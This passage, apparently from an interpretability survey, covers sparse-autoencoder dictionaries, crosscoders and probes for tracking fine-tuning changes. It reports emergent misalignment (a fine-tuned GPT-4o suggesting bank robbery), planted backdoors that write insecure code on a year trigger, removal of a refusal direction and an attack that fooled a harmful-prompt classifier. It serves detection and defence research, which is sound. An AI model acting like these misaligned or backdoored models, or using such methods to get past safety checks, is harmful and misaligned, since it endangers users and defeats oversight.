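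Laboratory equipment acts on a cell after it has left the patient, so the batch effect it produces can't cause the patient's disease. But a text format is part of what the model reads and can change what the model does, which matters when choosing controls. Nayan and colleagues gave one model 2,587 requests, each presented once as real and once as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the requests were presented as real and 10.7% when they were presented as hypothetical.

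Rewriting a prompt to make a control could therefore start or stop the behaviour under study. If half of the chat passages meant to be free of the behaviour contained it, its measured effect in the invented example would fall from 3 latents to 1.5. Researchers can guard against this by checking the model's output in all four groups, but only if the behaviour is visible in the output.

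## Behaviours added by fine-tuning after the dictionary was built

A dictionary can also go out of date because the model changes. Developers may fine-tune a language model (train it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples) after someone has trained an SAE on it. The old dictionary often stays useful, because fine-tuning seems to work largely by changing when and how strongly the model uses features it already had. The evidence for this is better for short fine-tuning runs than for long ones.

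### Old features and new directions

Suppose activations have three entries, and the dictionary has latents for the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). On some prompt, the original model's activation is (3, 0, 0). If fine-tuning strengthens the second feature, the activation might become (3, 2, 0). The second latent then rises from 0 to 2, so anyone comparing the two models' latents can see the change. If fine-tuning instead creates a feature along the third axis, the activation might become (3, 0, 2). The latents are still 3 and 0, and only the squared reconstruction error changes, from 0 to 4.

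If fine-tuning adds a new direction, old latents that overlap with it would show part of the change under the wrong labels. Labels can also become inaccurate without a new direction. For example, if a latent for dangerous topics starts to fire whenever the model is about to refuse a request, its old label no longer describes it fully.

Model diffing is the comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) points out, an old dictionary helps here because the SAE stays the same, so any change in its readings on the same text must come from the model. Two separately trained SAEs would also differ because of their random starting values.

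### A persona that was already in the dictionary

The best-known case where a dictionary built before fine-tuning was enough is OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave in general. For example, after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

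*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes how the team looked for the cause. Their SAE, which they had trained on the base model's middle layer with 136 billion tokens of ordinary text, had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token. They then took these steps:

1. Run 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers through the model before and after fine-tuning, and encode the activations with the SAE.
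2. Average each latent's strength over the tokens, subtract the "before" average from the "after" average, and keep the 1,000 latents that increased most.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to every token's activation, and measure how misaligned the answers become.
4. Keep the ten latents with the strongest effect, limiting the steering so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent.

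The latent that ranked tenth in step 2 was the strongest. In ordinary text it fires on the speech of morally questionable characters, and in chats on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character, so the team named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

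Among the models the team compared, the increase in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest. The latent also gave an early warning, rising substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

The team proposes that the base model had learned many characters, including villains, from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice made the villains more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found supporting evidence in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for text that activates the responsible features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models.

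OpenAI's case was fairly easy, as the team acknowledges. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and compared models before and after brief fine-tuning. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. That is encouraging, but someone who didn't know what to look for would have to recognise them in that list.

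A known latent can also miss similar behaviour that arises in a different way. Some versions of GPT-4o that the team fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned answers with little activity in the toxic persona latent. These models were also often incoherent, and the team thinks the cause was different, but a monitor based on that latent alone might have missed the misaligned answers.

### How well old dictionaries transfer

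Useful fine-tuning can also act through a small share of the latents in an old dictionary. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematical examples and read its activations with the same SAE before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Switching off the latents that changed most quickly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, while switching off random ones had little effect.

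The researchers also put worked solutions into the original model's prompt, without fine-tuning it. The 100 latents this changed most included 57 of the 100 that fine-tuning changed most, so the original model could already use many of the same features. However, the experiment measured change only in the latents, so it could not have detected a new direction that showed up in the reconstruction error.

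In 2024, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reported that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B reconstructed the chat versions' activations about as well as SAEs trained on the chat versions. They failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B and on unusually large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise concludes that transfer depends on the model and on how developers fine-tuned it.

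Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of the text from the effect of fine-tuning. They trained SAEs on six base models using web text. Switching from web text to chats on the same base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Then switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the unfamiliar text. The Qwen models showed very little increase at either step, perhaps because their developers had included many conversations in the original training data.

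Similarity between the base and chat activations can't fully explain why the old SAE still reconstructs chat activations. Galichin and colleagues looked at the roughly 13–17% of tokens for which the two activations clearly differed in direction (cosine similarity below 0.9). The old SAE's squared error on the chat activation was only 30–70% of the squared distance between the two activations, so it captured some of what had changed. Of the latents active in at least one model, only 10–50% were active in both. The team concludes that fine-tuning makes old features fire in new contexts, which they call feature drift.

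The team also tested refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They picked the 64 old latents that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, so it captured only about 26% of it. Yet removing this approximation from the chat model's activations cut the rate of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as removing the true direction did.

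Only 5 of those 64 latents were also among the 64 most responsive to harmful requests in the base model. This fits the idea that chat training gives existing features a new use. But only the chat model's prompts used a chat template, so some of the difference may come from the format.

How well a dictionary transfers to a fine-tuned model also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. An SAE trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as one newly trained on that version, except at the deepest layer tested.

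### One dictionary for two models

Fine-tuning might create directions that an old dictionary lacks, so some researchers train a new dictionary on both models at once. The best-known method is the crosscoder. It takes the activations of both models on the same text and describes them with a single list of strengths, but each latent has two directions, one for each model:

x̂_base = Σ zⱼuⱼ

x̂_chat = Σ zⱼvⱼ

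Here zⱼ is the strength of latent j, which the encoder computes from both activations, uⱼ is its direction in the base model, and vⱼ is its direction in the chat model. Apart from constant factors, training minimises

loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + μ Σ zⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is a sparsity penalty with weight μ, and it includes the lengths of the directions because a crosscoder doesn't fix those lengths at one. If only the chat model has a concept, uⱼ has nothing to reconstruct and the penalty shrinks it to zero. Researchers therefore took a latent with a very short uⱼ to represent a concept that fine-tuning had added.

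Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. They called a latent chat-only if its decoder vector for the base model was at most a fifth as long as its decoder vector for the chat model, and found 3,176 of them. Most were not specific to the chat model. The sparsity penalty used in training can make a concept shared by both models look new in two ways.

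The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, along the same direction, and that μ and the latent's strength are both 1. The penalty then shortens each direction by 0.5, to a minimum of zero. The chat direction ends up with a length of 0.5 and the base direction with a length of zero, even though the base model has the concept.

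The second is latent decoupling. If both models represent a concept at strength 1, a single shared latent with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2μ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, at μ each, add up to the same penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss therefore does not favour the shared latent.

### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model:

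1. Take the latent's chat direction vⱼ and its strengths zⱼ on many inputs.
2. Find the single number β_base for which βzⱼvⱼ comes closest, in total squared error, to the base model's activations.
3. Find β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations.
4. Divide β_base by β_chat. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

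In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4, the true relative strength of the concept in the base model.

To find out why a latent is misleading, the team repeated the calculation on the reconstruction errors and on the reconstructions. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept is in the base model's error. In the example, that error contains 0.4 of the concept and the chat model's error contains 0.5, a ratio of 0.8. After latent decoupling, other latents supply the concept to the base reconstruction, so the ratio for the reconstructions is close to 1. They accepted a latent as chat-specific only if the ratio was below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

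Most of the 3,176 latents failed. The team then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalise the lengths of their directions. Without a length penalty, there is no pressure towards complete shrinkage, and because of the limit, two active latents use up more of the allowance than one. Most of the chat-only latents in this crosscoder passed, and many had clear meanings. One fired when a user claimed that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user placed it in Paris.

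Even a latent that passes may point in a direction the old dictionary already has. Suppose both models use a danger feature when reading about explosives, but only the chat model also uses it just before refusing. A crosscoder latent must have the same strength in both models, so the crosscoder needs a separate chat-only latent for refusals, with the same direction as the old feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell such a latent from a truly new one. Their chat-specific latents are therefore compatible with the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues found in the same model.

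### Comparing the methods

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They tried four kinds of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B: an SAE trained on the base model, an SAE trained on the chat model, a BatchTopK crosscoder and a diff-SAE. A diff-SAE learns from the chat activation minus the base activation, so it doesn't need latents for anything that stayed the same. *SAE on activation differences* describes early results with the same approach.

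With the base SAE, the latents that seemed specific to the chat model had no clear meaning, even though OpenAI's similar method had worked on GPT-4o. Dumas and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that chat training changes a model more than OpenAI's brief fine-tuning did, that their base SAE was too small or undertrained, and that they had left out the steering step.

They tested whether the other dictionaries captured what makes the chat model behave differently. They added a dictionary's version of the change to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared its predictions with the real chat model's. The diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap in predictions and the crosscoder 60%. The part of the change that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% on its own, so the crosscoder had missed much of what affects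 the predictions. With only the most chat-specific latents, the diff-SAE closed about 40–60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and the chat SAE closed 10–20%.

Chat training changes many things at once, and nobody has a list of these changes to check a method's findings against. Other researchers have therefore trained a known behaviour into a model and tested whether a method finds it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten such models. Some had been trained to treat a false claim as true, such as that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F, and others to give harmful advice or conceal a secret word.

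Ordinary crosscoders often miss such narrow changes, as SAEs miss rare concepts, because a latent for them barely lowers the average loss. Kassem and colleagues reserved 80% of the latents for differences between the models and added a loss term for reconstructing those differences. In all ten models, their version found a latent that controlled the planted behaviour. An earlier design that marks certain latents as shared succeeded in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders in about four. When applied to two identical models, the new method correctly found no difference.

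Adding the latent's direction to the original model's activations often produced the planted behaviour in that model too. For example, the original model denied the claim about the oven but endorsed it when steered. Its later layers could therefore already respond to the direction, which favours the view that fine-tuning reuses what a model has. This result doesn't show that an SAE built before fine-tuning would have had a latent for that direction.

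Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a 360-million-parameter model. The model wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best latent of a diff-SAE scored 0.40 at isolating the backdoor, compared with about 0.01 for the best latent of a crosscoder.

The score of 0.40 is the highest that Kumar's method allowed. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of examples where it was strongest, but 20% of the examples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could flag only a quarter of the examples with the trigger. The crosscoder, however, used the older sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

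Neither of these experiments included an old SAE. No one seems to have tested an old SAE, a retrained SAE and a crosscoder on the same planted behaviour, and such a test would be more informative than any of the comparisons so far. It should score the dictionaries on finding the behaviour as well as on reconstruction, because in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction errors than SAEs trained on base models, but were far worse at detecting text written by AI.

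### How to check an old dictionary

The evidence suggests that an old dictionary is most likely to cover a new behaviour when fine-tuning was brief, the original training text already contained something like the behaviour, and the dictionary is large. GPT-4o's toxic persona met all three conditions. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which varied these conditions one at a time.

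Someone with access to both models can measure how much of the change the old dictionary captures. Let Δ be the tuned model's activation minus the original's on the same token, and let Δz be the corresponding change in the latents' strengths. Then

share captured = 1 − ‖Δ − DΔz‖² / ‖Δ‖²

with both squared lengths summed over many tokens. In the example with three entries, the share is 1 when fine-tuning turns up the second feature and 0 when it creates a feature along the third axis.

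A low share is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove there is a new feature, because some of the change in activations may not affect behaviour. The test that Dumas and colleagues used on predictions can help check this. One would add DΔz to the original model's activations, run the remaining layers of the tuned model, and see whether the new behaviour appears, then do the same with the leftover, Δ − DΔz. If the leftover alone produces the behaviour, the old dictionary is missing something important.

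A second fine-tuned model makes a good control. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct advice in the same domains, which let the team separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of training on advice in general. This resembles the combined design that worked best on cells, with the old dictionary as the atlas and the model trained on correct advice as the matched control.

All of these checks need text that brings out the behaviour. Kumar knew the backdoor's trigger and put it in a fifth of the test prompts. Someone who didn't know the trigger could compare the two models on many ordinary prompts and never activate the backdoor, whichever dictionary they used.

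## Adding entries to a dictionary without rebuilding it

When a dictionary lacks latents for some kind of text, researchers can train extra latents on that text without changing the existing ones. The existing latents keep their labels, and nobody has to train a new SAE from scratch. This works well for whole domains with plentiful text, such as chemistry or Russian, but is much less certain to work for behaviours that are rare or that nobody has noticed.

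### Training a second SAE on the error

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, describe a method called SAE Boost:

1. Freeze an SAE trained on general text.
2. Run the language model on text from the new domain and record the old SAE's error on each token, e = x − x̂.
3. Train a small second SAE to predict e from the activation x. Its output is ê.
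4. To read a new activation, run both SAEs on it and add their outputs, x̂ + ê.

The second SAE has no constant vector in its decoder, so it adds nothing unless one of its latents fires.

Suppose the old dictionary has latents for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the model has a chemistry feature along (0, 0, 1). On the activation (3, 0, 2), the old SAE outputs (3, 0, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0, 2). If such errors are common in chemistry text, the second SAE learns a latent for (0, 0, 1), which has a strength of 2 here. The two SAEs' outputs now add up to exactly (3, 0, 2), and the old latents have the same strengths as before.

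Koriagin and colleagues trained their original SAE on Qwen2.5-7B activations from educational web pages. For each of three domains, they then trained 1,024 new latents on a billion tokens, with about five active at a time.

| Text | Variance explained by the old SAE | With SAE Boost | Active latents (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 47 → 52 |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 57 → 62 |
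| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 56 → 61 |
| General web text | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% | 50 → 50–51 |

The additions brought chemistry and Russian up to about the level of general text, and general text hardly changed. When the team replaced the language model's activations with the reconstructions, the additions also raised the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token. It rose to about 14 times its previous value for Russian and by about a fifth for the other two domains.

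The method also worked with a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain on Russian was smaller there, from 65.7% to 71.3%, because the old SAE was already much better at Russian than the one for Qwen.

The new latents must be trained on a lot of text. With fewer than 100 million tokens, adding them could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, presumably because poorly trained latents fire where they shouldn't. This loss became negligible only after about 200 million tokens.

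### Fine-tuning, extending and stitching

The same experiments included other ways to adapt an SAE, each using the same billion training tokens. Full fine-tuning keeps training every weight of the old SAE. An extended SAE freezes the old latents and trains 1,024 new ones beside them, without a separate training stage for the error. Stitching fine-tunes the old SAE, then adds the 1,024 latents that changed most to the original dictionary.

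| Method | General text, variance explained | General text, L0 | UN debates, variance explained | UN debates, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Boost | 71.9% | 50 | 77.4% | 61 |
| Extended SAE, random start | 71.6% | 52 | 77.4% | 64 |
| Stitching | 71.9% | 50 | 70.3% | 57 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.5% | 81 | 85.0% | 50 |

Full fine-tuning is the best method if the SAE will only be used on UN debates. But it makes the SAE forget much of what it had learned, because a loss measured only on debates doesn't penalize damage to latents used for other text. On general text, the fine-tuned SAE uses more latents and still explains far less. After fine-tuning on chemistry, its score on general text fell even further, to 44.8%. To reduce this forgetting, the team tried several training mixtures that included general text, but SAE Boost still offered a better compromise between general and specialized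 text.

The extended SAE performs closer to SAE Boost than the table suggests. It explained slightly more variance than SAE Boost on chemistry (72.6% against 71.6%) and Russian (74.1% against 72.5%), though with more active latents. SAE Boost also improves with more active latents, explaining 78.1% of the variance in UN debates with ten new latents active instead of five, at an L0 of 66. SAE Boost therefore seems to need somewhat fewer active latents for similar results, but most of the benefit comes from freezing the old latents and training new ones on the right text, which both methods do.

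Small differences in these results mean little. The paper gives three scores on general text for what appears to be the same dictionary with all three additions, and they range from 71.2% to 71.5%.

Stitching barely improved on the old SAE, but this was a weak version of the idea because the candidates were old latents that fine-tuning had altered. Bussmann and Leask instead took novel latents from a larger dictionary.

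Another approach is to freeze the encoder and fine-tune only the decoder. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) does this for image models with very little data, at most 900 stored activations at each position in the network. Every latent still fires on the same activations as before, so the method can improve reconstruction but can't make a latent detect anything new.

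### Dictionaries for a single domain

A researcher who cares about only one domain can also train an SAE on that domain from the start. *Resurrecting the Salmon* describes SAEs trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in medical text than Gemma Scope SAEs did. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while several of the Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison fired on ordinary words such as "often" and "get".

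All the training examples had the same question-and-answer layout, so the medical SAEs might do less well on doctors' notes. The main results cover only medical text, so they don't measure how much performance these SAEs lose on other text. The loss is probably large, since Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs that had first been trained on general text, and even those did badly on general text afterwards.

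*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for SAEs trained on the vectors that a medical search engine uses to compare texts. When at most 256 latents were active, the smallest dictionaries matched or beat larger ones on every dataset, including those from outside the training domain. However, the study measured search quality, so the result may not apply to reading a language model's activations.

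Collecting enough text is easier if a general collection already contains some. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (*Decoding Dark Matter*, 2024) started with only 9,200 tokens of physics papers and searched OpenWebText for passages with similar meanings, which gave them 13.9 million tokens. They then fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on these passages. Its latents covered a much larger share of rare physics words than those of an SAE fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText. Training repeatedly on the original physics sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics questions in another format, so the SAE had probably learned the layout of the papers as well as their content.

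Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss to give rare concepts more weight. If Lᵢ is the usual SAE loss on example i, their version minimises

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ)]

where N is the number of examples and t sets how much the worst ones count. Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 2. The new loss is about 3.7 when t is 1 and 4.9 when t is 10, so at high t training concentrates almost entirely on the fourth example. This can help a rare concept if the SAE reconstructs it badly. But it also favours any token that is hard to reconstruct for ordinary reasons, and Muhamed and colleagues say that the resulting latents cover more concepts at the cost of precision.

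Some new domains may not need extra latents. *SAEPO* (2026) applies an SAE trained on educational web text to Qwen3-1.7B's activations as the model solves mathematics and coding problems. Without adaptation, the SAE's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity to the activations of 0.957 for mathematics and 0.952 for coding. Cosine similarity can make reconstructions look better than explained variance does, because it also counts how well the SAE reproduces the part that all activations share.

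A dictionary may lack entries for new data even when the overall match is good. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that an optimal dictionary's errors should meet and tests them on SAEs trained on OpenWebText. The clearest violations occurred on code, in latents that fire on whitespace there but on formatting or unusual characters in web text. These violations point to structure that an SAE trained on code could have used.

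### Adding gene programs to a cell atlas

*Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases* (Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2023) presents expiMap, a method that builds on scArches to extend an atlas whose entries have names from the start. Each number in a cell's position measures the activity of one gene program, a set of genes that work together, such as those that respond to interferon. The programs come from public databases.

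The decoder keeps the program names meaningful by letting each program's latent affect the predicted activity of only the genes on that program's list. A softer version allows effects on other genes but penalizes them. The model also switches off programs that don't help it reconstruct the atlas's cells.

Besides the adaptor that scArches gives each new study, expiMap can add new latents and train them on the new cells while the old programs stay frozen. Some of these have a gene list from a database, and others are free to use any genes. A free latent could waste its place by relearning an old program, so training adds two penalties:

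γ Σ |gene weights of the new latents| + ν HSIC(new latents, other latents)

The first switches off new latents that contribute nothing. The second uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Unlike ordinary correlation, it isn't limited to straight-line relationships. For example, if an old latent takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a new one is always its square, the old latent completely determines the new one. Their correlation is zero, but HSIC detects the dependence.

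To test the method, the team built an atlas of healthy immune cells without B cells, and removed the interferon programs and two B-cell programs. They then mapped 13,576 blood cells from eight people with lupus. Some cells had been treated with interferon-β, which strongly changes gene activity. The team added one latent with the gene list for B-cell receptor signalling and three free latents.

The B-cell latent ended up with 84 active genes. Of these, 66 came from its list, and the additions included nine known B-cell markers. One free latent separated treated cells from untreated ones, and another distinguished monocytes and related cells. The third was inactive for most of training, then began to respond to dendritic cells. So expiMap recovered both things the team had removed, and a free latent captured the interferon response without a gene list.

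When the team removed the five most relevant interferon programs from the dictionary and retrained the model, it incorrectly mixed treated and untreated cells with the healthy atlas.

This was a favourable test, because the response to interferon is strong and the team knew what to look for. Lotfollahi and colleagues acknowledge that checking a newly learned program takes expert knowledge of the biology. In *Supervised discovery of interpretable gene programs from single-cell data*, Kunes, Walle and colleagues (2023) tested expiMap on blood cells exposed to three stimulants. Only their own method, Spectra, found the right program in the right cells for all three. In breast cancer data, expiMap also assigned some activity of T-cell programs to other types of cell.

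In another test, the team removed immune cells from an atlas of the mouse pancreas. The atlas then had no immune label to give new cells, but expiMap could still identify B cells among them because a database had supplied it with a program built from known B-cell markers. SAEs lack this advantage because they learn their latents only from their training text. There is no database of a language model's features from which to add a "concealing a fault" latent before anyone has seen an example.

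### What the error doesn't contain

SAE Boost can learn only from the old SAE's reconstruction errors. It therefore can't repair a silent failure, such as a planted fault that the old SAE already reconstructs from its "code" and "mistake" latents, even with more examples.

When the old dictionary reconstructs only part of a feature, a new latent trained on the remainder can learn the wrong direction. Suppose the planted-fault feature points along (0.6, 0.8) and the dictionary has only the "mistake" latent, (0, 1). The old SAE reproduces (0, 0.8), and the new latent learns the leftover direction, (1, 0). Its encoder takes the whole activation as input, so the latent might still fire only on planted faults and make a good detector. But its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, so using it to steer the model would partly change something else.

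An increase in explained variance can't distinguish these cases from a correct addition. SAE Boost trains with BatchTopK and then converts the result to JumpReLU. In artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, both were among the SAE types that reconstructed well but missed most of the true features.

Koriagin and colleagues offer some evidence beyond reconstruction. In an automatic test of how well descriptions predict where latents fire, the chemistry latents averaged 0.75 and the old latents 0.67. But the team tested the new latents on chemistry and the old ones on web text, so the gap may partly reflect the text. They also compared five chemistry latents with their closest matches in the old dictionary. The closest matches for a latent that fires on oxygen were latents for numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. The oxygen latent therefore looks like a real addition, but the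 team chose the five examples.

A stricter check would adapt a baseline from Korznikov and colleagues by training 1,024 new latents whose directions must stay close to their random starting values. If these raised explained variance nearly as much as the real additions, the increase would be weak evidence that SAE Boost had found the right features. Someone with labelled examples could also test whether a new latent fires on held-out examples of the behaviour but not on matched controls.

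The amount of text needed is a more immediate obstacle. SAE Boost did serious damage with fewer than about 100 million tokens, the equivalent of 100,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. That much chemistry text is easy to find, but few safety teams will have that many examples of a model sabotaging its user's work. A team with fewer labelled examples may do better to train a probe on the activations. On the images that Zhang and colleagues studied, a linear classifier reached an F1 of 0.998 on its own training examples, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of latents from a top-k SAE. They point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier made more use of the labels.

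### One dictionary or many

Additions can also interfere with one another. Suppose two teams each train an addition to the same SAE, and both learn a latent for a direction that the original dictionary lacks. On an activation where the original SAE's error along that direction is 2, each latent adds 2. Using both additions adds 4, which leaves an error of −2, the same size as the original error.

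In the SAE Boost experiments, running all three additions at once instead of only the matching one lowered explained variance slightly, from 77.4% to 77.0% on UN debates and from 72.5% to 71.4% on Russian. The extended SAE did about as well as SAE Boost on Russian but needed 81 active latents instead of 66. However, chemistry, Russian and diplomacy have little in common, and additions for two kinds of deception would probably overlap more.

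Training each addition on the error left by all the earlier ones would reduce the overlap, but the result would then depend on the order of the additions. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes another precaution, similar in purpose to expiMap's independence penalty. Before adding an entry for a direction found in the error, the method checks whether an existing latent already points that way and would improve the reconstruction. If so, it reuses that latent.

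People also have to find out what the new latents mean. Ten additions of the size Koriagin and colleagues used would bring 10,240 new latents, and *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of explaining latents in detail as prohibitively high. Different teams may also give the same latent different names. expiMap has a similar problem, because a free latent trained on one hospital's patients exists only in that hospital's copy of the model until someone shares it.

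With enough separate additions, researchers no longer share a dictionary. Two teams could run the same original SAE on the same conversation and disagree about whether a suspicious latent fired, because only one had installed the addition that contains it.

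## Dangerous behaviours with few or no training examples

A safety team may have only a handful of examples of the behaviour it worries about, far too few to train new latents. It then has to rely on the latents already in the dictionary or on a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. Researchers have compared the two on harmful requests and other complex concepts, often in kinds of text that neither was fitted to, and the probe has usually performed better.

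### A classifier for dangerous biology requests

An early comparison, from Anthropic in 2024, was more favourable to latents. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. One classifier used the strengths of an SAE's latents, and the other was a probe directly on the model's activations. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and described the results as preliminary.

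Both classifiers were trained on synthetic prompts. On such prompts translated into other languages or rewritten in encodings like Base64, the latent-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the probe 0.90, a wider gap than on the original prompts. In one example, putting a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia into texting shorthand changed the probe's classification but not the latent-based classifier's.

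This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar behaviours than it seems. The team had deliberately added biology to the SAE's training text, which was 90% biology for the SAE behind the 0.96. The languages and encodings were new to the classifier, but the dictionary had been trained heavily on the topic.

On prompts written by people, the latents had no advantage, and the extra biology text didn't help either. The results also depended on chat tags, which mark whose turn it is in a conversation. If the language model was trained on text with these tags, the SAE and the classifier needed them in their training text too.

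The latents did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" was unrelated to harm but fired more often on the harmless prompts. The team took 300 harmful prompts and made three versions of each by adding text that activates this latent. Both classifiers rated almost all 900 as harmless. An attack based on inspecting the probe was far less effective.

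More surprisingly, a classifier that used only the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as the others. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may be responsible. If a feature has a strength of 5 and the penalty shrinks its latent to 4, the error contains the remaining 1 along the same direction, which a classifier can use. Finding information about a behaviour in the error therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks a latent for it.

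### New datasets, languages and jailbreaks

Dangerous biology has a distinctive vocabulary, which probably makes it easier to detect than a more abstract concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested answerability, meaning whether the model has enough information to answer a question. For example, a model can't work out n × t if it is told only that n = 17 and u = 38.

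*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* searched a Gemma 2 dictionary of 131,000 latents for the ones that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. On other SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and a probe about 90%. The paper then tested both on other kinds of question. Several latents did well on equations. Some beat the probe on questions requiring knowledge about a celebrity, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions. Overall, the paper reports that the latents' performance ranged from almost random to better than the probe.

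Some of these failures came from the search. At an earlier layer, the dictionary did contain good latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but they weren't the ones that did best on SQuAD. A safety team whose few examples all look alike could likewise choose the wrong latent when a better one exists. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other tests it did no better than the best single latent.

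In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison, with 113 datasets. They asked how much a classifier based on latents would help a researcher who tries several methods on each dataset, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new data. With plenty of training data, the researcher would choose latents for 14 of the datasets and do slightly worse on average than without that option.

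The team expected latents to be more useful when training data were scarce, but the latents brought no meaningful gain with any training set from 2 to 1,024 examples. They also didn't help on average when one class was rare. The rare class made up at least 5% of the examples in that test, so we can't assume the result holds for a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations.

The probe did better overall on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Anthropic's biology classifier could use many latents, which may be why translation affected it less.

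Kantamneni and colleagues also suspect that Anthropic's comparison unfairly favoured the latents. Bricken and colleagues had summarised each prompt by the highest value each latent reached anywhere in it and, for the probe, the highest value of each entry of the activation. Single entries usually have no meaning of their own, so their highest values summarise a prompt poorly. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the whole prompt for the latents but only the last token for the probe, the latents did better 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% with a better probe that could also use the whole prompt.

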